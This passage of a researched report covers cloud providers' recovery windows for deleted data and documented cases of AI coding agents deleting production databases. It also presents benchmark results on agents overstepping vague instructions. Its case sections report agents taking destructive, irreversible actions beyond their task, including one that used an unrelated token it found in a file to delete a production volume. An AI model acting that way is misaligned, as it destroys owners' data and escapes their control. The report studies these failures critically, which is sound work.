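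The customer first has to create a retention rule. AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?* explains that a rule can cover every disk in a Region or only disks with a certain tag, a label that the customer attaches. If no rule matches, AWS deletes the disk permanently. A caller who can edit tags could therefore get around a tag-based rule by removing the tag before deleting the disk. Once a disk is in the bin, nobody can remove it early, according to AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin*. The first rule for disks in a Region may not take effect immediately, so creating it just before a risky clean-up may leave the disks unprotected.

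DynamoDB, an AWS database service, gives owners longer to undo a deletion if they have turned on point-in-time recovery. This feature backs up a table continuously, so the owner can restore it to any second in a chosen period. If someone deletes the table, AWS makes a final backup and keeps it for 35 days at no extra charge, according to AWS's *Enable point-in-time recovery in DynamoDB*.

The feature is off by default, and the `PointInTimeRecoveryStatus` field shows whether it is on. Another field, `ContinuousBackupsStatus`, is ENABLED for every table, even when nobody can restore the table to an earlier moment. A coding agent that reads the wrong field could report that an unprotected table has backups.

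Deleting a DynamoDB table also means the owner can no longer choose which point in time to restore. Suppose a faulty program scrambles a shop's prices on Monday. While the table exists, the owner can restore Sunday's data. If someone deletes the table on Tuesday, AWS keeps only Tuesday's version, with the scrambled prices. An owner can also lose history without deleting the table. Shortening the recovery period from 35 days to one day immediately discards the older backups, and lengthening it again doesn't bring them back.

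Azure customers put related resources, such as a web server and its database, in a resource group, which they can delete with one request. Boyini (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer who had deleted a group containing a database server that there was no supported way to recover the group, the server or its databases. Azure's soft delete keeps a deleted database server recoverable for 1 to 7 days, but only if an administrator configured it before the deletion. Some other resources may survive when their group is deleted. For example, Azure keeps the record of a deleted key vault under the subscription, the larger account to which the group belongs.

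### Web consoles and commands

Several services protect people who use the web console better than they protect programs. For example, when someone uses the console to delete a database in Cloud SQL, Google's managed database service, the option to take a final backup is selected by default. The basic command in Google Cloud's *Delete instances* doesn't include a request for a backup. If a coding agent copies that command, the database's own settings determine whether Google makes one.

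The owner can close this gap in advance. Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL backups overview* describes a setting that makes Cloud SQL take a final backup whenever someone deletes the database, whichever interface they use. A deletion request that contradicts the setting fails. A company can also require final backups for all its databases with an organisation-wide policy.

An RDS database created in the web console keeps its automated backups for seven days by default, but one created from the command line keeps them for only one day, according to AWS's *Backup retention period*. The same period applies if someone deletes the database and asks AWS to retain those backups, so the owner of a database created from the command line with the default setting has about a day to notice the deletion.

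Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords and access tokens, normally keeps a deleted secret recoverable for at least seven days. AWS's *DeleteSecret* lists an option, `ForceDeleteWithoutRecovery`, that skips this waiting period. AWS tells customers who want this option to use the command line or the API.

This option is useful because nobody can create another secret with the same name in the web console during the recovery window. A developer who deletes and rebuilds a test system several times a day will soon run into this restriction and may add the option to the clean-up script. The script then skips the window for any secret it deletes, including a production password if somebody gives the script the wrong name.

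Until April 2026, Railway also had a recovery window for deletions made in its dashboard but not for those made through its API. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts had relied on the API carrying out each request immediately. Immediate execution is convenient for a script that someone has tested many times, but a coding agent often writes a new command for each task. Cloud KMS and AWS KMS avoid the problem by applying a waiting period to every key deletion, whether a person or a program requests it.

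### Discovery, decision and restoration

A recovery window is useful only if someone notices the deletion early enough. Let W be the length of the window, D the time until someone discovers the deletion, C the time the team takes to decide what to do, and R the time the restoration takes. The team can recover the data if:

D + C + R < W

R includes only work that has to finish before the window closes. Cancelling a key's deletion takes one request, so R is close to zero. Restoring a Google Cloud project also takes one request, but its services may then need up to 36 hours to work fully. That delay lengthens the outage but doesn't count towards R unless some of the project's data expires in the meantime.

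D is often the largest of the three. If someone deletes a Cloud SQL database without a final backup, the owner has four days to ask Google support for help. If the deletion happens at 5 p.m. on a Friday and a colleague notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 of those 96 hours have passed. Over a four-day Easter weekend, from 5 p.m. on Thursday to 9 a.m. on Tuesday, 112 hours pass and the owner misses the deadline.

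Automatic notices can shorten D, but only if they arrive early and reach the right person. AWS sends its "deleteVolume" event when a disk permanently leaves the Recycle Bin, not when it enters, so a team that relies on that event learns of the deletion too late to undo it. Google emails the user who shut down a project and any technical contacts the company has listed. If a coding agent used a developer's credentials, that user is the developer, who may be asleep, so listing a technical contact gives the company a second chance to notice.

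People may also misjudge how much time they have. Google Cloud's guide to destroying keys gives a default wait of 30 days, but *gcloud kms keys versions destroy*, the reference page for the command, still gives 24 hours. Google's Cloud SQL pages also conflict. One says that no recovery is possible without a final backup, while the other tells customers to contact support within four days. An engineer who reads the more pessimistic page might give up on data that Google could still restore, even though trying the restoration or asking support takes little effort.

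#### A database deleted and noticed within minutes

An engineer tries to delete a test database but deletes the shop's orders instead. An alarm goes off three minutes later. The team takes 20 minutes to work out what happened and two hours to restore the data, so D + C + R is 2 hours and 23 minutes. Every recovery window in the table is much longer than that, but some of the deletions listed have no window.

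On Azure SQL Database, with the usual seven-day window, the shop has its orders back that afternoon. On RDS, if the engineer's command skipped the final snapshot and kept no automated backups, W is zero and the three-minute alarm doesn't help. RDS may still list the database as "deleting" at 2:03 p.m., but according to AWS, nobody can cancel the deletion once it has begun. The team has to restore an older snapshot or contact AWS support.

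When an engineer deletes a Cloud SQL database without a final backup, recovery depends on Google's support staff. If they succeed, they restore the database with its old network addresses and all the backups it had when it was deleted. This can be more convenient than restoring from a final backup, which may give the database a different address and require someone to reconfigure the programs that use it.

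#### A key that nobody misses until the monthly restart

The same shop restarts its servers on the first of each month. On 3 March an engineer mistakenly schedules an encryption key for deletion after seven days, the shortest wait AWS KMS allows. The key protects the servers' disks, which keep working because they are already attached. AWS deletes the key on 10 March. The servers fail to restart on 1 April, 22 days after the last chance to cancel the deletion.

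With the default wait of 30 days, AWS would have deleted the key on 2 April. The team would have discovered the problem with one day left to cancel the deletion.

More generally, suppose the servers restart every T days and the engineer is equally likely to make the mistake on any day of the cycle. The chance of discovering it in time is (W − C − R) / T, capped at 100%. The table assumes that the team needs one day to find the cause and cancel the deletion.

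| Waiting period | Chance with monthly restarts (T = 30) | Chance with quarterly restarts (T = 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 20% | 7% |
| 30 days | 97% | 32% |
| 90 days | 100% | 99% |
| 120 days | 100% | 100% |

AWS caps the KMS wait at 30 days, so the last two periods aren't available there. A company with quarterly restarts therefore needs another way to notice the deletion. An alarm when someone schedules a key for deletion reduces D from weeks to minutes, which makes even a seven-day wait long enough. Google Cloud offers such an alert for its own keys.

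### The least recoverable necessary part

Most systems consist of several resources, and the owner may need all of them. If someone deletes them together, the recovery window for the whole system is the shortest window of any necessary part:

W(system) = min(W₁, W₂, …, Wₙ)

Suppose a script deletes an encrypted RDS database on 1 June and keeps its automated backups for 35 days, the longest period available. The script also schedules the database's key for deletion in seven days. AWS deletes the key on 8 June. The backups remain until early July, but nobody can read them, so the company has only seven days to recover the database instead of 35. AWS still charges for the backups until they are gone.

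A part is not "necessary" if the owner can replace it. A deleted network has no recovery window, but Terraform can rebuild it from the configuration files. An administrator can usually reset a lost database password. If a part has several copies, the one that lasts longest determines its recovery window. In this example, a second backup encrypted with a different key and kept for 35 days would have given the company all 35 days to recover.

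If the deletions happen on different days, the deadline for recovery is the date the first necessary part becomes unrecoverable. For example, a key scheduled for deletion on 1 June with a 30-day wait is lost on 1 July, before a database backup made on 20 June and kept for 14 days expires on 4 July.

A machine image in the AWS Recycle Bin, from which customers start new servers, depends on disk snapshots. AWS warns that if the bin keeps images for 30 days but snapshots for only seven, the image will still be in the bin on the eighth day but customers won't be able to restore it. It therefore advises them to keep snapshots at least as long as images.

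Google Cloud projects have a similar limit. An owner can restore a deleted project within 30 days, but Google says that its files in Cloud Storage may be gone after seven days. Soft delete doesn't extend the seven-day period.

Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly backups for 27 days and monthly backups for 89 days. However, Railway's *Backups* says that customers can restore them only into the same project and environment. If someone deletes the project, customers can therefore use its backups only within the project's 48-hour recovery window, even if the last monthly backup was a day old. Wiping a volume, which empties the disk without deleting it, also deletes all its backups.

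Azure's support forum has given conflicting advice about whether databases can be recovered after their server is deleted. A reply on Microsoft Q&A (2025) told a customer to create a new server and restore the deleted database to it. About two weeks later, Boyini wrote that the databases can't be recovered once the server is gone. It is safer to assume Boyini is right. Customers who need more time can set up long-term retention, which keeps database backups for up to 10 years, but they must do so before the deletion, according to another answer on Microsoft Q&A.

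### Why providers allow final deletion

Keeping deleted data costs money. AWS charges the normal price for a disk in the Recycle Bin, so keeping one there for the maximum of seven days costs about a quarter of its monthly price. When Google Cloud introduced soft delete for files, it told customers to turn it off before 25 August 2024 if they wanted to avoid all charges for it.

The cost depends on how much data a customer deletes, not on how much it stores. A company that keeps 100 terabytes in a bucket and replaces 10% of it every day would pay to store an extra 70 terabytes of deleted files with a seven-day window, and an extra 900 with a 90-day window. A museum with 100 terabytes of scans that it almost never deletes would pay practically nothing extra for either.

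This explains why the database company Instaclustr turned soft delete off. Instaclustr already keeps most of its customers' backups for seven days before expiring them, and soft delete would have held each expired file for another week. Turning it off is reasonable for routine expiry, but it also removes the protection against someone deleting the backups by mistake.

Privacy law is another reason. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to erase people's personal data on request and without undue delay in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs it. Article 12 normally gives the company one month to tell the person what it has done. A company that couldn't purge anything for 90 days would struggle to confirm an erasure within that month. AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB now supports configurable point-in-time-recovery periods* (2025) gives compliance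 rules that require shorter recovery periods as a reason for letting customers shorten DynamoDB's.

However, most erasure requests concern one person's records, which the company can delete while the database keeps running. These requests are therefore a weak reason to let one command destroy the entire database immediately. They are a better reason not to keep every backup for years, since old backups still contain the deleted records.

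Companies also want to remove leaked secrets. If a developer uploads a file containing a password to a shared bucket, the security team will want to delete it along with any earlier versions that colleagues can still open. The team has to replace the password anyway, because someone may already have copied it, and the old file is harmless after that. Until then, a recovery window adds little danger, because nobody can read a soft-deleted file on Google Cloud or a secret awaiting deletion on AWS without first restoring it, which requires permission.

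Deleted resources can also tie up names and quotas while they remain recoverable. Azure customers can't reuse the name of a deleted key vault until its recovery window ends or someone purges it. Disks in AWS's Recycle Bin and deleted Google Cloud projects still count towards the customer's limits. A team that creates and deletes hundreds of test systems a week could reach those limits.

### Longer mandatory windows

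These reasons justify short windows for some data but are much weaker for encryption keys. A key takes up almost no space, so a long wait does little harm unless the company is destroying the key to erase data by a deadline. AWS allows 180 days in Payment Cryptography, which suggests that the 30-day maximum in KMS is a choice rather than a technical limit. Raising that maximum would help companies whose servers restart every quarter.

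Keeping all deleted files and disks recoverable for a long time would be expensive, and customers would look for ways around it. Owners can instead decide in advance which data doesn't need protection. Google Cloud recommends keeping temporary files in a separate bucket with soft delete off, and AWS lets customers exclude disks with certain tags from the Recycle Bin. Deciding in advance is safer than choosing an option in the delete command, because someone about to delete the wrong database believes it is the right one and sees no reason to keep a copy.

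A provider can go further and fix the window when someone creates the resource, as Google Cloud does for keys and Microsoft does for key vaults, but then nobody can lengthen it later. If an administrator gives a Google Cloud key a 24-hour window and later wants a longer one, the company has to create a new key and re-encrypt its data.

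## What have AI agents deleted in cloud accounts, and what was recovered?

In 2026, coding agents deleted the production databases of a course platform, a company that sells software to car rental firms, and a personal website. Staff at the cloud providers restored the databases of the course platform and the software company from copies that the owners couldn't see. The website's developer had to rebuild some of the content. In all three cases the agent was trying to do something harmless and was wrong about what its command would delete.

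### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its course platform stored two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries in an RDS database. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS.

The agent advised Grigorev to keep the new website separate. He overruled it because sharing the course platform's existing private network would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Changes to the new website therefore went through the same Terraform set-up as the platform. According to Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he had also kept the platform's test and production versions in a single state file.

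That state file was on his old computer, although he thought it was in S3. At about 10 p.m. the agent ran `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply` on his new laptop. Without the state file, Terraform had no record of the existing system and started to build it again. Grigorev expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred. He was running the agent in a mode that skips permission requests, so the apply had started before he could object. He stopped it, but Terraform had already created some duplicate resources.

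He asked the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. In the interview he recalled telling it not to touch production and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, including the state file, and copied the archive to the laptop. He pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the old resources with the new ones.

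The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the current state file with the older one that listed production. Grigorev didn't notice. Some of the duplicates were hard to delete one at a time, so the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, arguing that Terraform could cleanly remove what it had created. This would have been sensible with the state file from earlier that evening, but with the older one the command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the cluster of servers that ran the platform.

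The missing state file caused only the duplicates. Restoring the correct state file in the middle of the clean-up led to the deletion of production. Without that file, `terraform destroy` would have had no record of production to act on. Many retellings leave out the swap. Fortune attributes the deletion to a small mistake in setting up the new laptop, which confused the automation about what was safe to delete. Readers of such accounts might conclude that the safest response to a missing state file is to restore it at once, which is roughly what Grigorev did.

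Grigorev wrote in his newsletter that he didn't stop the agent from running the command, though in the interview he remembered agreeing to it. He doesn't blame the agent, but he said that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run a destroy, because he knows exactly what that does. He was only half watching when the agent did both.

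At first he expected a short outage, because RDS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. But he found that the console listed no snapshots, because RDS had deleted the automated backups along with the database. AWS support later told him that the request had clearly been to delete everything.

Grigorev's support plan didn't let him open a technical ticket, so he upgraded it around midnight, which added about 10% to his bill. By about 12:30 a.m. AWS had confirmed that it still held a snapshot. After a call of 40 to 60 minutes, the support engineer passed the case to an internal team. The snapshot appeared in Grigorev's console at about 10 p.m. on Friday, most of a day after AWS had found it.

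Grigorev recreated the database from the snapshot and found 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers alone. He wrote that AWS had restored everything. If this was the snapshot from 2 a.m. on Thursday, as his account suggests, it can't have contained homework submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion, when students on one course were working through the final modules. He doesn't mention any missing homework, so either the gap was too small to matter or AWS had a more recent copy.

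### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an agent deleted the company's production database on Friday, 24 April 2026. Some retellings give 25 April, the day PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

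In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume. This required a token, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete production data.

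The agent then sent a single `volumeDelete` request with the ID of a volume that held the production database. Crane says that the deletion took nine seconds and that Railway's API required no confirmation.

Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers over a customer's account. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. The narrower tokens he describes mostly limit where a caller can act. A token restricted to staging should have stopped this deletion, but one for the whole project might not have if staging and production belonged to the same project.

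When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and it hadn't read Railway's documentation. It also listed the rules it had broken, and most news reports led with this "confession".

The confession is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model. A language model asked to explain a disaster can write a plausible explanation from the conversation, whether or not it describes what led to the action. The main rule the agent quoted was also narrower than the headlines implied. It prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and didn't mention cloud resources. The claim about staging is more credible because it fits Crane's independent report of a task in staging and a deleted volume in production.

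The volume's backups disappeared too. Crane concluded that Railway stored them in the volume itself, partly because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the backups only looked unavailable, but Crane had no way to tell over the weekend whether they still existed.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database,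 but the payment system was still billing them.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. According to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), Crane and Cooper both said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. The "30 hours" in many reports is how much time had passed when Crane published his post, not the length of the outage or the time to recovery.

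### Conflicting accounts of what PocketOS recovered

Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the data was restored "apparently in full" and reproduces a post in which Crane thanks God for the recovery. But The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports both that Railway restored the data and that a three-month gap remains.

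The Deep Dive is probably wrong about the three-month gap. The backup that PocketOS used on Saturday, before Railway found its own copy, was three months old, and the article seems to have combined the two restorations. Crane also had no obvious reason to exaggerate Railway's success. He had contacted lawyers and publicly told other customers to reconsider using Railway, yet after Sunday he agreed with the company that it had restored the data.

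A smaller loss is possible, because neither company has said how old Railway's copy was. If Railway made it on Friday morning, for example, it would have lacked any bookings made between then and the deletion. The recovered database also couldn't contain bookings that rental companies entered over the weekend into the version restored from the old backup. Someone would have had to merge the two sets of records, which is harder than restoring either one.

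It is also unclear which kind of backup Railway used to recover the data. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether it was one the customer had set up or one of Railway's own disaster backups. Cooper told Leib that his team had restored PocketOS's backups, and mentioned both kinds. The Deep Dive credits the disaster backups. The difference matters to other customers because only the disaster backups would help someone who had never set up their own.

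### What Railway changed

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (1 May 2026) announced the company's new 48-hour window for undoing API deletions and linked it directly to the agent's use of a token found on a developer's machine. Railway also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups and promised to make clear how much access each token gives.

With the new window, Crane could have undone the deletion himself on Friday afternoon, since he noticed it within minutes. But Abdelwahab's claim that the same problem can't happen again goes too far. A customer who discovers a deletion on the third day will still depend on Railway's staff. The agent in this case could also make any other request that its token allowed.

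Railway presented the change mainly as a response to AI agents, which it described as faster than people and less aware of the difference between staging and production. But the danger wasn't limited to agents, and Railway's staff had explained the missing window to a customer 11 days before the PocketOS deletion.

### Two Railway customers with less publicity

On 13 April, the user antjanlaban deleted the wrong volume while trying to repair a PostgreSQL service that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The user sent a `volumeDelete` request, as the PocketOS agent later did. The employee who called the deletion permanent quoted a warning from the API documentation. The forum software eventually marked the thread as solved and closed it for inactivity.

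The user also posted a nearly identical appeal in a second thread, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), which received no replies. The user later marked that thread as solved without reporting a recovery. Railway may have found the data and answered privately, or the user may equally have been closing a duplicate, since the employee had asked customers not to open them. Neither thread mentions an AI agent.

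PocketOS and antjanlaban lost their volumes to the same request within two weeks of each other. Crane also went more than 30 hours without an answer, but he reached the chief executive, and he got his data back half an hour after Cooper became involved. His post had more than 6.8 million views by 29 April. The comparison suggests that publicity helped him recover the data but doesn't prove it, because the two volumes may have had different backups.

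In May a helper on the forum turned down docrocket-mad's request for the check that Railway had done for PocketOS. The helper's reason was that a valid SQL command, `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE`, had deleted the tables of the customer's science education business inside a running database. The request also relied on two claims that the customer mistakenly attributed to Railway and that are not in Abdelwahab's post: that PocketOS had no backups configured, and that disaster backups had rescued it.

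The customer had copied the database's files before restarting anything, but closed the thread while still trying to rebuild the tables, so the outcome isn't public. In a final message, the customer asked Railway to state clearly that its backup feature doesn't guard against such commands, and complained that the PocketOS post had led people to expect wider protection. Nobody in this thread mentions an agent either, but a coding agent with the database password could have sent the same command.

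Railway recommends that customers with production databases combine scheduled volume backups, point-in-time recovery and exported copies of the data. Point-in-time recovery would have suited this customer best, but it has to be enabled before the destructive command runs.

### The Kiro outage at AWS

An agent can also cause an outage by deleting something its operator can rebuild. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers used. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

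Amazon disputed the report. In *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, it blamed user error in the form of a role with the wrong permissions, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their AWS bills, in one of 39 Regions. The Decoder adds that the Region was in mainland China. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and it now requires a second person to review production access.

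The two accounts conflict less than their headlines do. In its post, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment or give a duration for what it calls a brief interruption. The role's excessive permissions explain how the agent was able to delete a production system, but not why it chose to. The deletion required both the permissions and the agent's choice, so calling it either an AI failure or a user error leaves out part of the cause.

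The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon had earlier said only that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, which does not rule out an internal problem.

None of these accounts describes a loss of customer data. The case therefore provides little evidence about recovery, except that deleting and rebuilding can take a service offline for hours even when the operator knows how to rebuild it.

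### A comparison command that emptied a database

On 28 July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 reset the production database of a developer's personal project, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The database ran on Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL. The developer had given the agent direct access to the database and permission to run commands and repair its structure without asking.

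The agent was using Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's tables consistent with an application's code. Developers record each change to the tables in a file called a migration. The command `prisma migrate diff` compares two versions of the tables and can use a "shadow database", a disposable database that Prisma empties before replaying the migrations in it. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address as that of the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the production database.

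Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, published on a Russian security news site, that the reset affected all 22 tables, whose contents included nearly 130 records about software tools, 21 comparisons between tools, and the site's users and reviews. Prisma then began rebuilding the tables from outdated migrations. Two tables, which held blog posts and access keys, disappeared completely because the old migrations didn't include them.

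The agent noticed the problem within minutes, stopped to check the damage and told the developer that it was responsible, but the data was already gone. Antipov reports that backups saved only part of it and that the developer could restore much of the rest from other sources. The AI Incident Database states that the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Rebuilding works only for some content, since a developer can rewrite a software tool's description but can't recreate a visitor's deleted review without a copy.

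"Diff" is a common name for commands that only compare files, so a reviewer who looked for words such as "delete" or "destroy" would probably have approved the command. A lock on the Supabase project that covered only control-plane requests, as Azure locks do, would not have helped either, because the agent never tried to delete the database server.

Two days after the incident, Madden (2026) wrote for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that coding agents "keep wiping production databases", and announced that Prisma version 8 would have neither a reset command nor a shadow database.

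### The cases compared

The table includes the two Railway customers for comparison, although neither reported using an agent. "Protection" means any copy or setting that made recovery possible, including copies the owner didn't know about.

| Case | Command | Protection | Who restored the data | Time to restore | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | `terraform destroy` | A snapshot that only AWS staff could see | AWS staff, then Grigorev | About 24 hours | Nothing reported, but perhaps up to 21 hours of homework |
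| PocketOS, April 2026 | `volumeDelete` | Copies held by Railway, and the company's own backup from three months earlier | Railway staff | About two days | Nothing, according to Crane and Railway |
| Railway customer, 13 April 2026 | `volumeDelete` | None that staff offered | Nobody, as far as the threads show | No known restoration | Apparently the production data |
| Railway customer, May 2026 | `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE` | Database files that the customer saved afterwards | The customer was trying | Unknown | Unknown |
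| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Not published | Not published | AWS | 13 hours, according to the Financial Times | No data loss reported |
| Personal project on Supabase, July 2026 | `prisma migrate diff` | Partial backups and content kept elsewhere | The developer | Not published | Some of the original content |

At DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and the Supabase project, the agent mistook production for something disposable. It used a state file, a volume ID or a database address without checking what it referred to. Grigorev had told his agent to leave production alone, but that instruction works only if the agent knows that a command will affect production. The customer who deleted the wrong Railway volume on 13 April made a similar mistake.

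According to the Financial Times, Kiro deleted the environment it was trying to delete, and its mistake was treating deletion as an acceptable way to make the change. A check that the agent had found the right resource would have prevented the other three deletions but not this one.

None of the owners in the table restored everything themselves from protections they had set up beforehand. Grigorev's nightly backups were deleted with the database, and Crane's surviving backup was too old. Owners who quickly restore a recent snapshot probably don't publish the story because it is less interesting, so these cases don't show that ordinary backups usually fail.

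### What case reports can't show

The number of public cases depends on how often agents delete the wrong thing and on how often somebody reports it. If agents wrongly delete N production databases in a year, and each deletion has a probability r of becoming public, the expected number of public cases is:

Public cases = N × r

Ten public cases could mean 20 deletions if half became public, or 10,000 if one in a thousand did. Nobody has measured the fraction of deletions that become public. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many tasks agents carried out with access to production, and no provider has published that figure.

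Railway's user count is little help in estimating how often agents delete data. In a May 2026 interview, Latent Space's *Railway*, Cooper said that the company had three million users and was gaining 100,000 a week. Dividing the one famous deletion by three million could give a misleadingly low rate, because many of those users may have had no production data or may never have given an agent a token. The calculation would also leave out any unreported deletions.

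In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, a user wrote that Google's coding tool Antigravity, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, had wiped an entire Supabase database while trying to fix an administrator's login. The user had only a few active clients and expected to recover their information manually. The post attracted very little attention, while millions of people saw Crane's post about a similar mistake at a business whose customers were stranded at rental counters.

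The people who publish also have reasons to do so. Grigorev writes a newsletter for engineers, and Crane was trying to get an answer from his provider. A company with lawyers and a public relations department might prefer to say nothing, especially if it had lost customers' data. Large companies may be missing from these reports because they have better protections or because they are better at keeping accidents private. The Kiro case became public when people spoke to a newspaper, before Amazon had published a report.

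Claude models were involved in the deletions at DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and the Supabase project, but this doesn't show that Claude deletes more databases than other models. Claude Code is popular, so it would appear often in such reports even if every model made mistakes at the same rate. The cases also involve different versions of Claude with different permissions, so they are a poor guide to whether newer models are safer.

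We also can't tell from these cases whether agents are more dangerous than people. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing that would require counts of mistakes and comparable tasks for both agents and people, which Amazon didn't publish. News coverage is biased toward mistakes made by agents. Reporters wrote at length about the agent that sent `volumeDelete` on 24 April, while the customer who had sent it on 13 April got one reply on a support forum.

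Incident databases have the same problems because they rely largely on the same reports. The AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" but omits the recovery. A researcher relying on such summaries would count PocketOS as a permanent loss. Counting news articles would also inflate the total, since the AI Incident Database lists three reports for the single Supabase deletion.

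New reports continue to appear. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season from a production server. It is unclear whether the server was in the cloud. Such reports could keep appearing even if agents are becoming more careful, if the number of people using them grows faster than the error rate falls.

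Cooper told Latent Space that an agent let loose on production without safe ways to copy and test data will eventually delete the database. "It's not a matter of if, but when," he said. His company sells the safer tools he has in mind, but the arithmetic supports him. If an agent has a probability p of destroying the database on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in n tasks is:

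P(at least one deletion) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

This risk approaches 100% as the number of tasks, n, grows, however small the probability per task, p, is. The same is true of a human engineer. For a company that gives an agent 1,000 such tasks a year, the annual risk is about 0.1% if p is one in a million and about 63% if p is one in a thousand. The published cases are consistent with either value of p.

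## How often do agents delete the wrong thing in tests and in ordinary use?

In one large test, coding agents given vague instructions went beyond what the user wanted in a quarter to a half of runs. In records of ordinary use, developers rarely report damage that is hard to reverse. A company cannot use either result to estimate how likely an agent is to delete its production database, because the test uses artificial tasks and the records omit any deletion that nobody complained about.

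### Vague instructions in UnderSpecBench

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a harmless request omits information they need. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old code branches, rolling back a release or removing expired files from storage. Each task is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

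Each task has one complete instruction and 31 other versions derived from it, which makes 2,208 prompts in total. The prompts differ in how clearly they state the action and how precisely they identify its target. The vaguest ones use phrases such as "the old one", which could refer to several objects. The prompts also vary the "blast radius", meaning how far the damage from a mistake would spread. Half of them place the operation on a contained system, and half on a shared or production system where nobody could undo it.

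Only the prompt's wording changed between versions, so differences in behaviour come from the wording. The agents ran commands without asking anyone to confirm them. After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state. It counted the run as a "safe success" only if the agent changed the right object and nothing else. An agent that changed a wrong object, or used a broader command than the task needed, had overstepped even if it completed the task.

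The table shows how the results changed from the clearest or least risky wording to the vaguest or riskiest.

| What the wording varied | Runs in which the agent acted | Safe successes among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the action | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% |
| Certainty about the target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% |
| Blast radius | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% |

Agents did the most harm when the prompt was vague about the target. If several objects fitted the description, they tended to pick a plausible one and go ahead. When the prompt named the object, they could often work out what the user wanted done, but they still overstepped in about a third of the runs in which they acted.

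The blast radius made almost no difference. The agents acted about as often on production systems as on test systems, although a careful engineer would hesitate longer before changing production. Outright refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs. The test used just two levels of blast radius, so a blunter warning might have had more effect.

Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but a larger blast radius had little effect on how often they asked. Ji and colleagues suggest that this is because a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means. When a dangerous command has a clear target, the agent can only ask for permission.

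### Acted runs and all runs

The paper's abstract gives the share of runs that crossed a boundary as 55.8% to 67.8%, but that range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The table lists both rates for the five pairings of agent and model. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that works with many models, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| Agent and model | Safe success, all runs | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, acted runs only |
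|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
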